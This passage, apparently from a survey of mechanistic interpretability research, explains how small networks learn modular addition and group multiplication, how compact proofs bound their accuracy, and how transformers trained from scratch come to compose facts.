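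The comparison of formulas is stronger evidence, because it tests a specific formula against all 205,379 logits. However, the Clock formula explains three quarters of the variance in the logits of a network that doesn't use the Clock, because the two formulas share a cosine. Nanda and colleagues reported similar figures for some of their dropout networks. A fit at that level is evidence that a network uses waves, but it doesn't show how the network combines them.

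### Attention strength and width

To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues trained networks between the two extremes. They replaced each attention matrix M with

$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J$$

where J is a matrix of ones and α, the attention rate, runs from 0 (constant attention, as in Model A) to 1 (ordinary attention, as in Model B).

At a width of 128, networks learned the Pizza at low attention rates and the Clock at high ones, with a clear transition between them. Across widths from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that width helps the linear layers more than attention, because an attention weight remains a single number however wide the network is. They didn't test this explanation separately.

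Networks with standard attention don't always learn the Clock. After several tries at a width of 1,024 and an attention rate of 1, Zhong and colleagues obtained a network that had learned the Pizza by their criteria, with a gradient symmetry of 99.5 percent and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Other networks fell between the two algorithms, possibly because some of their circles worked as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

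A network's method can also change during training. One network with ordinary attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early on, but the pattern gradually disappeared. If we search earlier checkpoints for the finished network's circuit, as the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues do, we could miss a different circuit that handled the task earlier in training.

The map of the two algorithms includes only networks whose embeddings form clean circles. These were 34 percent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. In the rest, the main directions of the embedding traced lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues thought these networks were using other algorithms.

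*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation of the curves. The plots show two principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. If both components come from the same frequency, the plot is a circle. If they come from different frequencies, the plot is a looping curve, even though each frequency has its own circle. So at least some of the apparently unusual networks may use ordinary waves that the plots mix together.

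### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem reconstructs a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder limits the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number in the range belongs to both sets.

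A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to divide by, so McCracken and colleagues replace exact cosets with approximate ones. Their model of a "simple neuron" receives a wave in a plus a wave in b of the same frequency f:

$$\cos(w_f(a-s))+\cos(w_f(b-t)),\qquad w_f=2\pi f/n$$

Here n is the modulus and s and t are shifts. The neuron's output raises the logits of answers near s + t, where "near" means within a few steps on the circle for f. With n = 59 and f = 17, a step is 7, because 7 × 17 is one more than a multiple of 59. A neuron centered on 0 therefore raises the logit of 0 most, then those of 7 and 52, then those of 14 and 45. Neurons with other frequencies raise the logits of other sets of answers, and the right answer is the one in all the sets.

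This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random and equally strong, a number proportional to log n is enough to separate the right answer from the others. For one choice of constants (a lead of about 16 percent of the maximum logit, with a probability of one half), the requirement is m > ln n, where m is the number of frequencies. For n = 113, ln n is about 4.7, close to the five key frequencies in the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. This match is weak evidence because other constants would give another number, and McCracken and colleagues don't know which ones suit real networks. Their better evidence is that the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically when they trained networks on moduli from single digits into the thousands.

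They also found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies, as the networks of He and colleagues did at P = 23. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cuts the number to a handful, but McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

In a test of the simple-neuron model, accuracy stayed at 100 percent when fitted waves replaced the neurons. This held over large parts of a grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten seeds at each setting. In deeper transformers, the layers after the first also needed waves in a + b. When n was 66, which is composite, the networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, as the analogy with the theorem suggests.

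These findings conflict less with those of Zhong and colleagues than the word "universal" suggests, because the two groups use "algorithm" differently. Zhong and colleagues mean how the part of a network that handles one frequency combines a with b, while McCracken and colleagues mean the strategy of the whole network, which they accept that very different Clock and Pizza circuits can carry out. Both logit formulas peak at a + b at every frequency, so adding the logits from several frequencies singles out the right answer with either circuit. Evidence for the shared strategy therefore doesn't count against the distinction between the circuits. The strategy is also too general to predict a particular network's errors, such as whether a network with only one circle would fail on opposite numbers.

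### Does Model B use the Clock?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the distinction between the Clock and Pizza circuits. They argue that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. They downloaded the published Clock and Pizza models of Zhong and colleagues, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, and examined each group's inputs to the ReLU over all pairs (a, b).

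A Clock network should have computed the angle of the sum by this stage, so all pairs with the same sum should land on the same point of a circle. In both models, however, the pairs filled a disc, as the midpoints between points on a circle do. Two principal components explained more than 99 percent of the variance. The neurons in the supposed Clock network also responded most strongly when a was close to b, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as characteristic of Pizza networks.

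Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, for simple neurons, the shape depends on the shifts. If each neuron applies the same shift to a and b, the inputs to the ReLU depend only on the sum of the two embeddings and form a disc. If the shifts are independent, the positions of a and b remain separate and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case can produce the circle of a Clock. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, they did find a torus, with four components that each explained about a quarter of the variance.

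Their result is hard to reconcile with all of Zhong and colleagues' measurements of Model B. The asymmetric gradients don't necessarily contradict it, since a gradient describes what would happen if an embedding moved to a value that no real input has, and the disc describes only real inputs. The effect of distance is harder to explain. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle, Model A's accuracy dropped to zero at certain differences between a and b, while Model B's didn't depend on the difference. If Model B used only midpoints, it should also have had trouble with numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle. The small part of the variance outside the disc might contain products of waves that matter for those pairs, but testing this would require removing that part and checking the model's answers.

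The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than either paper's. Model B is more like a Pizza network than its label suggests, but it responds differently from Model A in ways that the shared disc doesn't explain. Mixed circuits are plausible, since in the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, attention multiplied waves at only two of the five key frequencies, and the MLP did most of the multiplication at the other three.

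### A network that draws its answer

In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, to add modulo 23. The model received images of two handwritten letters, with A to W standing for 0 to 22, and had to draw the letter for their sum. A separate image classifier read the result. The training set contained 90 percent of the pairs. Each pair (a, b) was on the same side of the split as (b, a), so the model couldn't answer a held-out pair by recalling the answer to the reversed pair.

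A single-layer model grokked when each letter had one fixed image. Its attention layer used waves at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. At the input to the next layer's nonlinearity, products of a wave in a and a wave in b had largely replaced the waves in a or b alone.

Kim and colleagues then checked whether these products formed the waves of a + b that the trigonometric identities require. At frequency 1, the product of the cosines had a coefficient of 138,910 and the product of the sines −139,849. The coefficients were nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. Across the four frequencies, the expected products explained 87 to 96 percent of the variance.

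This is closer to the Clock than to the Pizza, because the multiplication happens before the nonlinearity, where a disc of midpoints would contain sums of waves rather than products. The result counts against a general claim that networks never learn Clock-like circuits, although Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied other architectures. But Kim and colleagues didn't measure gradient symmetry or distance irrelevance, and they described this circuit's activations without ablating them.

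When the images were more varied, with 256 per letter, a model with attention followed by a feedforward layer (the equivalent of an MLP) failed to generalize, and making it wider didn't help. Adding another feedforward layer before attention raised held-out accuracy to 94 percent. That layer grouped different drawings of the same letter together, so attention received something closer to a symbol. Kim and colleagues call this grokking too and compare it to their runs with four images per letter. In those runs, however, held-out accuracy jumped before training accuracy had levelled off, so they show a phase change without the delay.

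The larger model seems to do its arithmetic early in denoising. Kim and colleagues interrupted the 50 denoising steps, inserted a noisy image of a wrong letter, and then resumed the process. The model could correct the letter if it was inserted at an early step, but never from step 20 onward. In ordinary runs, the classifier identified the right letter in only about half of the images at step 32, so the answer was fixed well before the letter was legible.

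The waves in its activations also spread over more frequencies as drawing progressed. Across seven moduli and two sets of handwritten characters, the step of greatest acceleration in this spreading predicted the step at which correction failed (R² = 0.84). The same spreading occurred when the inserted letter was correct, so it reflects the stage of the process rather than whether the model has made a mistake.

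### Extrapolating from one circuit to another

Circular waves recur in transformers, simpler networks and diffusion models, so a reasonable first hypothesis is that a new network trained on modular addition uses them too. How the network combines the waves is much less predictable, and can change with the strength of attention, the width, or whether the embeddings are added together or placed side by side. Two networks can give the same answers to every addition problem and still respond differently when an experimenter changes their embeddings.

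Two networks that behave identically may therefore use different circuits, and a measure designed for one may mislead when applied to the other. Restricted loss, for example, keeps only the waves of a + b. In a Pizza network, this replaces the factor that depends on a − b with its average, about 0.64. The measure would then hide the circuit's main weakness, because nearly opposite numbers would appear to get as strong a signal as any other pair.

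## Rival explanations of group multiplication, and proofs that test them

Group multiplication, a harder task related to modular addition, led to a sharper disagreement than the one over the Clock and the Pizza. Two research teams trained nearly identical networks on it and reverse engineered them, but described different algorithms. Both descriptions passed causal tests. A third team then tried to resolve the disagreement by turning the explanations into mathematical proofs about the networks' accuracy.

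### Rearranging three objects

The task is to combine rearrangements. There are six ways to rearrange three objects A, B and C in a row, counting the one that changes nothing. Doing one rearrangement and then another has the same effect as one of the six, and each rearrangement has an inverse that undoes it. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and this one is named S₃. They call combining two elements of a group multiplication.

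The numbers 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113. The sum of any two is in the set, adding 0 changes nothing, and adding 113 − n undoes adding n. A network that learns modular addition is therefore learning the multiplication table of a particular group. In S₃, unlike in modular addition, order matters. If we start from ABC, swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives BCA, but making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

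Most of the research concerns S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, whose multiplication table has 14,400 entries. The networks have one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on the left input a to a number that depends on the right input b, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by a separate output weight for each possible answer c. The correct answer is ab, which means "apply b, then a".

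### Matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) generalized Fourier multiplication to any finite group. Their algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that the product of two elements' matrices is the matrix of their product, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

For S₃, suppose the three places in the row are the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each rearrangement is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is 2 for the rearrangement that changes nothing, −1 for the two rotations and 0 for the three reflections. To multiply a by b, the network would look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them, and score each answer c by

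$$\text{logit}(c) = \mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

If c is the right answer, $c^{-1}$ undoes ab and the trace reaches its maximum of 2. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations by the angle $w_k n$, and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. So the algorithm Nanda and colleagues found is a special case in which each key frequency corresponds to one representation.

S₅ has seven irreducible representations, meaning ones that can't be broken down into smaller ones. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two of them. The sign representation gives each permutation a 1 if an even number of swaps produces it and a −1 if an odd number does. The "standard" representation gives each permutation a 4 × 4 matrix. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. The embeddings had rank 17 out of a possible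 120, which matches the 16 entries of the 4 × 4 matrix plus the one sign.

The causal tests also came out as predicted. Removing the parts of the hidden activations that correspond to the standard matrix ρ(ab) raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than uniform guessing (about 4.79). Removing the parts that depend on a or b separately did not raise the loss. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the relevant neurons with the exact matrix entries, the loss fell by 70 percent.

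They also computed versions of restricted and excluded loss for this network and found the same sequence of memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. The sign representation appeared around epoch 250 and the standard one around epoch 50,000. In another run, the network grokked in two stages because it learned its representations at different times.

Across seven groups and two architectures, every network appeared to use the same general algorithm, but the choice and number of representations varied with the random seed. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that networks share a family of circuits rather than one specific circuit.

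The multiplication step was the weak point. In the neurons that handle the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3 percent of the variance, and ρ(a) and ρ(b) for most of the rest. The ablations show that the network depends on that 11.3 percent, but not how a layer that adds two numbers and applies ReLU could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices.

### Cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same architecture on S₅ and S₆ and looked at the sums that go into each ReLU. Most neurons' inputs took only a few distinct values, and permutations that produced the same value formed a coset.

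Cosets are easiest to see in S₃. If we sort the six rearrangements by where they send the object in the first place, we get three sets of two. The rearrangements that leave that object where it is form a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside S₃, and the three sets are cosets of this subgroup. We could also sort the rearrangements by which object they bring to the last place, which gives a different division into three sets.

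In S₅, a neuron can use both ways of sorting to check whether ab moves the object in place 1 to place 5. Suppose b moves that object to place m, and a moves the object in place n to place 5. Then ab does this exactly when m = n. In an example from Stander and colleagues, one input contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on its coset, and the other contributes the negative of one of these numbers. The sum is zero when the places match and nonzero otherwise. ReLU removes negative sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed fires in those cases. When either neuron fires, the network can rule out every answer that moves the object from place 1 to place 5. S₅ has 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and ending places, and together their results identify every permutation.

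The researchers measured how closely a neuron follows the cosets of a subgroup H with

$$C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{gH}\mathrm{Var}\left[f|_{gH}\right]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]}$$

which is zero when the neuron's input f is constant within every coset. They searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 of S₆ for the best match to each neuron. Across 228 networks, more than 99.2 percent of neurons scored below 1, and most of those scored below 10⁻⁶. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, and it fell only to 98 and 99 percent in the other two.

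Stander and colleagues then tested the coset circuit by changing the networks. Accuracy fell to zero when they reversed the sign of one input's contribution, which should destroy the cancellation, and stayed at 100 percent when they reversed both, which should preserve it. They also replaced ReLU with absolute value, which should make each neuron a cleaner detector of zero, and the loss dropped from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³.

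They argue that most of the evidence for the matrix algorithm fits an algorithm based on cosets equally well. They found no stored matrices and no matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. In their account, the logits resemble traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that contain both ab and c. For the standard representation, this count is almost the same as the trace, because the trace equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. We therefore can't tell from the form of the logits which algorithm produced them.

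Stander and colleagues also report a result that the matrix algorithm doesn't predict. The output weights of neurons that used the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4 percent, compared with −0.2 percent for neurons that used different but related subgroups. The latter neurons often share a representation, so the network seems to organize its neurons by coset rather than by representation.

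### Vectors that the matrices permute

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure in these networks that both earlier papers had missed. Each of the six matrices permutes the three arrows that run from the center of the triangle to its corners. Wu and colleagues call such a set of vectors a ρ-set. For the standard representation of S₅, the ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

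They found that the network has a neuron, or several that act as one, for each pair of vectors v and v′ in the set. All of them share one further vector u. Up to scale, their combined output is

$$\text{logit}(c) = -\sum_{v,v'} \left(v\cdot\rho(c)v'\right)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left[v\cdot\rho(a)u - u\cdot\rho(b)v'\right]$$

The matrices only permute the vectors, so we can relabel the terms of the sum without changing its value:

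$$\text{logit}(c) = -\sum_{v,v'} \left(v\cdot\rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})v'\right)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left[u\cdot(v-v')\right]$$

For the right answer, $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$ is the element that changes nothing, so the first factor is v · v′. The arrows have length 1 and point to the corners of the triangle, so v · v′ is 1 if v and v′ are the same arrow and −½ if they are different. The ReLU is zero when they are the same, so only the pairs with −½ remain, and the minus sign makes their contributions positive. A wrong answer moves some arrow v′ onto a different arrow v, which changes −½ to 1 for that pair and lowers the score. The network can therefore find the right answer without computing the matrix ρ(ab) as a separate step.

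This description explains the findings behind each earlier account. Each neuron's input weights are combinations of the entries of one representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues reported. The weights are also constant on cosets, because all the permutations that send v to the same vector form a coset. Wu and colleagues prove that weights have both properties exactly when they come from a ρ-set.

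It also explains why networks learned the standard representation of S₅ much more often than the sign-standard one, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. Both representations use 4 × 4 matrices, but the smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for sign-standard. A complete circuit therefore needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for sign-standard, and Wu and colleagues' networks had only 128.

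They object that the matrix algorithm treats the ReLU step as a black box, and that the coset circuit leaves too much undetermined. Many choices of weights cancel when they should, but some of these also come close to cancelling when they shouldn't, which would produce errors. The coset account also omits the output bias, which the networks have, and doesn't explain why each neuron uses a single representation.

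Wu and colleagues then repeated the causal tests of the coset account on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so these networks can't be using the coset circuit.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, modulo 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
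| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had an effect in the same direction in both groups. Even the effect of replacing ReLU with absolute value, which Stander and colleagues considered strong evidence for cosets, has a more general explanation. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and in these networks the contributions from x nearly cancel. The replacement therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, which lowers the loss of a network that is already accurate.

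The coset account could have failed these tests, so passing them was some evidence for it. But the tests couldn't distinguish it from other algorithms with the same symmetries. The ablations by Chughtai and colleagues have a similar weakness.

### From an explanation to a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test of an explanation, which is to use it to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The test measures how close the bound is to the true accuracy and how much computation the proof takes.

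The proof begins with the explanation's simplified version of the network. For each input, a program called the verifier calculates how far the right answer's logit is above every other logit in this simplified network. It then calculates how much the real network's logits could differ from the simplified ones, assuming the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. If the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right on that input. The share of inputs that pass this test is a lower bound on the real network's accuracy. A wrong explanation can lower the bound but can't make it false, because the verifier checks the explanation against the actual weights.

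Anyone can get a perfect bound on a network's accuracy by running it on every input. This brute-force proof requires no understanding, so an explanation counts under this method only if it shortens the proof. A bound stating that accuracy is at least zero requires no computation but is uninformative. Researchers call a bound at or near this level vacuous.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP, and about 8,300 weights. The head gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copies the number it attends to.

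There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. The number of cases the verifier must check is then proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴. Even shorter proofs examine the parts of the network separately and combine their worst cases.

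| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Subcubic, attention simplified | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Subcubic, attention simplified further | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column estimates how many free parameters remain once we accept the structure the proof assumes. Across their 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, and they conclude that compact proofs both require and provide understanding. Part of this link is automatic, because a proof has to check whatever its assumptions leave free. In the table, the link comes from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the rest. The rounded figures for the three subcubic proofs show no clear relationship.

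Several proof strategies treat the matrix that determines attention as if only a number's size mattered. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was higher for networks that fit this assumption more closely, so the bound varies with how faithful the explanation is to the network as well as with proof length. The clearest of these trends explained 41 percent of the variation.

The bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one algebraic trick for bounding sums, the subcubic guarantee fell from 70.2 to 34.9 percent, even though the explanation and the networks had not changed.

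The main obstacle is how errors accumulate. If we add 100 independent errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, the total is usually around 0.1, but a proof has to allow for them all having the same sign and adding up to 1. The attention matrix is a product of several smaller matrices, and simplifying the product as a whole causes little error. When Gross and colleagues instead simplified each factor and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became vacuous. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up to the worst case in practice.

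### Guarantees for the S₅ networks

Wu and colleagues applied the method to the rival explanations, using 100 networks trained on S₅. In a simplified network that follows the ρ-set description exactly, the logits depend only on $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, so the right answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one by the same margin for every pair of inputs. The verifier can therefore find this margin by running the simplified network on a single pair. It spends most of its time bounding the difference between the simplified network and the real one.

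This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. For 45 of the 100 networks, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent. The bounds averaged 50.4 percent, but they clustered near 100 percent and at zero. The coset explanation gave a bound of zero for every network, and Wu and colleagues could not obtain a useful bound from the earlier matrix explanation either.

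Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of the 100 departed from their description, because either u varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The bound averaged essentially zero for these 45 and 91.7 percent for the other 55, which gives the overall average of 50.4 percent. All 100 networks had the properties reported in the two earlier papers, and nobody had noticed that about half of them worked differently in detail. The proportion that departed from the description was 48 percent for S₄ and 78 percent for A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects.

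A bound of zero doesn't refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset verifier may have given too low a bound, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves informal choices. The coset explanation accurately describes individual neurons but is too incomplete to guarantee anything about the whole network.

The saving in time is also modest. The figure of 0.75 seconds excludes the time spent finding the explanation. The researchers automated that search and ran it several times per network, keeping the explanation with the best bound. But brute force takes time proportional to the cube of the group's size, and their verifier to its square, so the advantage should increase for larger groups. The method gave no meaningful bound on the loss, even for S₅.

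### The MLP as numerical integration

The corresponding gap in explanations of modular addition was the MLP. Yip and colleagues filled it for a constant-attention network that adds modulo 59 by the Pizza method. In this method, the MLP must double the midpoint's angle to get the angle of the sum.

Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, φ. Yip and colleagues found that its output weights form a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ (R² above 0.99). The directions of the neurons that share a frequency are spread around the whole circle. Adding up their outputs therefore resembles estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles, one for each neuron, and the exact area is

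$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

This works because ReLU distorts a cosine into a wave with components at the original angle, at twice that angle, and others. The shift of 2φ in the output weights makes the doubled component add up across neurons, while the other components cancel when summed around the circle. A pattern in the weights therefore accounts for the doubling, which Zhong and colleagues had confirmed by checking every input. Yip and colleagues report that the pattern holds in another 150 transformers.

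Using more rectangles lowers the maximum error, because the integrand changes at a limited rate and so can't move far from the top of a narrow rectangle. At one frequency, the neurons' directions were 0.054 radians apart on average, which implies about 116 neurons. If they were evenly spaced and equally weighted, the simplest version of the bound would limit the error to about 20 percent of the integral's average size. The real network's uneven spacing makes the bound looser. Yip and colleagues still obtained bounds below 100 percent, their criterion for a useful one, without running the MLP on all 59² inputs. These bounds show that the MLP approximates the integral, but they don't guarantee the whole network's accuracy.

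### How far proofs can go

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess a mechanistic explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. In principle the method applies to any mechanistic explanation, but the networks in these three papers are very small. The S₅ networks have about 46,000 parameters after merging the matrices that act in sequence, and the modular-addition result covers one MLP layer of 512 neurons.

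For such networks, a tight bound that takes little compute to verify is better evidence than ablations. It covers every input and holds even in the worst case for whatever the explanation omits, whereas an ablation substitutes one chosen value. But the bound applies to a single set of weights, so a proof about a trained network can't show whether the circuit replaced a memorizing solution.

Such proofs are more necessary for larger networks, which have too many possible inputs to test by brute force. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. But the method is also weakest for larger networks, because unexplained errors can compound with each additional layer. A proof also requires precise definitions of the inputs and the right answer, which are available for group multiplication but not for most uses of language. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case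 bounds with heuristic estimates of how errors typically combine. This might keep the bounds informative in deeper networks, but they would no longer be guarantees.

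## Multi-step reasoning in transformers trained from scratch

A network can solve any modular addition problem using only the rule it has learned. Language models also have to store facts, and many questions require them to combine two or more. To study this, researchers have trained transformers from scratch on invented facts, so that they know exactly which facts and combinations the network has seen. The networks have to reason implicitly, which means answering without writing out intermediate steps.

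### Two kinds of held-out question

A network can generalize to some held-out examples and fail on others. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, an early extension of grokking from arithmetic to syntax. Their training data fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one not. For example, "The dog is barking" becomes "Is the dog barking?" whether we move the first "is" or the main clause's "is". The two rules give different results only for sentences like "The dog that is barking is hungry". In what Murty and colleagues call structural grokking, a network adopts the structural rule long after its accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences has levelled off, so the change doesn't show up in that accuracy.

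*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) made a similar distinction for facts. In its composition task, a network that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in". Michelle is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but doesn't appear in the question.

The actual data contained only arbitrary symbols. It had 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with 20 facts per entity, for a total of 40,000 facts. The network trained on every fact individually and on two-step questions that used only 38,000 of the facts. The other 2,000, called isolated facts here, never appeared in a two-step question during training. One test set contained new combinations of the 38,000 facts, and the other contained questions in which both facts were isolated.

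The comparison task also requires two facts. The network learns 20 attributes, such as age, for each of 1,000 entities and has to answer, for example, whether one entity is younger than, older than or the same age as another. Each attribute has 20 possible values, and 10 percent of the facts are isolated.

### Results

The network was an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer with roughly 57 million weights outside its embeddings. In the main composition run, it trained on 273,600 two-step questions, or 7.2 for each of the 38,000 facts. Training accuracy passed 99 percent after about 14,000 steps, when accuracy on new combinations was at most 9.2 percent. Accuracy on new combinations became nearly perfect only after about 50 times as many steps. The network never succeeded on the isolated facts, even after 2 million steps.

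The network also grokked the comparison task, and this time it learned to handle the isolated facts. Both tasks involve looking up two facts and combining them, so the accuracy curves alone don't explain why the network failed with isolated facts on only one task.

The ratio of two-step questions to facts determined how long the delay lasted. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7 percent before the network had fitted its training data. This run shows that a network can learn implicit multi-step reasoning without the delay, although *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes it as an ability that emerges through grokking.

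When Wang and colleagues added entities and kept the ratio fixed, the delay measured in epochs hardly changed. They conclude that the distribution of the training data matters, not its size. But in their design the ratio also determines what share of all possible two-step questions training includes. Each fact leads to an entity with about 19 usable facts of its own, so a ratio of 7.2 covers about 38 percent of the questions and a ratio of 18 covers about 95 percent. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the distribution from the effect of coverage.

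This fits the idea of circuit efficiency. In the main run, a network that memorized everything would have to store 313,600 items, while one that looked up two facts in turn would need at most two copies of the 40,000 facts. Doubling the number of entities doubles both figures. In modular addition, by contrast, a larger training set increases only the amount that a memorizing network must store.

### One lookup after another

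Wang and colleagues combined activation patching with the logit lens to find the circuit. The logit lens applies the network's final output matrix to an intermediate activation to see which token the activation most resembles. They used 300 two-step questions from the training set of a run with a ratio of 9.

A composition question has three tokens: an entity, a first relation and a second relation. To test an activation at the first relation, the researchers replaced that relation with another that changed the answer, saved the new activation, and copied it into the original run. They counted how often this changed the network's answer. They repeated the test at other positions and layers and at many checkpoints.

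After grokking, the circuit divided at layer 5. The lower layers looked up the first fact and stored the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. The second relation remained at its own position, where changing the earlier tokens didn't affect it. The upper layers used the bridge entity and the second relation to look up the second fact.

When the network had just fitted its training data, patching the bridge activation had very little effect on the answer. The effect grew greatly during grokking, although the network answered the training questions correctly throughout. This is good evidence that the network changed how it answered those questions. Wang and colleagues infer that it had previously linked all three tokens directly to a memorized answer, but they didn't identify the memorizing circuit.

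The logit lens already revealed the bridge entity before grokking because training on single facts requires the network to produce it at the first relation, whether or not the network uses it for two-step questions. At that position, the network has read only the first entity and the relation, which make up the complete question for the single fact.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, confirmed that the bridge can be readable from a network's activations even when the network doesn't use it to answer. In their eight-layer network, the logit lens recovered the bridge for 92.1 percent of the facts used in two-step training questions before the network could answer any new combinations. They therefore used a stricter form of patching, in which they copied the supposed bridge from one question into another and counted a success only if the network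 then gave the answer implied by the new bridge and the second question's last relation. If the copied activation stood for Michelle and the second question ended in "born in", the answer had to become 1964. This almost never worked during memorization. After generalization it worked mainly in the middle layers, at the first relation, which supports the location Wang and colleagues had found.

Ye and colleagues also found that activations for the same bridge entity in different questions started out scattered and became more alike as the network generalized. In larger networks this happened well before accuracy rose, so a network that represents the bridge entity consistently must still learn to use that representation.

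### Why isolated facts fail

Wang and colleagues' circuit explains the failure on isolated facts. The second lookup happens in the upper layers, so those layers need their own copy of any fact used there. Storing that copy lowers the training loss only if the fact appears as the second step of some training question. An isolated fact can be stored in the lower layers alone, where the network can use it to answer a single-fact question but not for a second lookup.

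In the comparison task, the circuit's lower layers retrieve the two entities' values in parallel, each at its entity's position, and the upper layers compare them. Because the network retrieves every fact in the same layers, it can use an isolated fact as easily as any other.

This parallel circuit also worked when some facts were missing. In a harder version of the task, the network never saw the values of certain entities, only some comparisons between them and other entities. It still answered 99.3 percent of test questions correctly, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing, and it had inferred most of the missing values. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the facts as text, scored at most 37.3 percent. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

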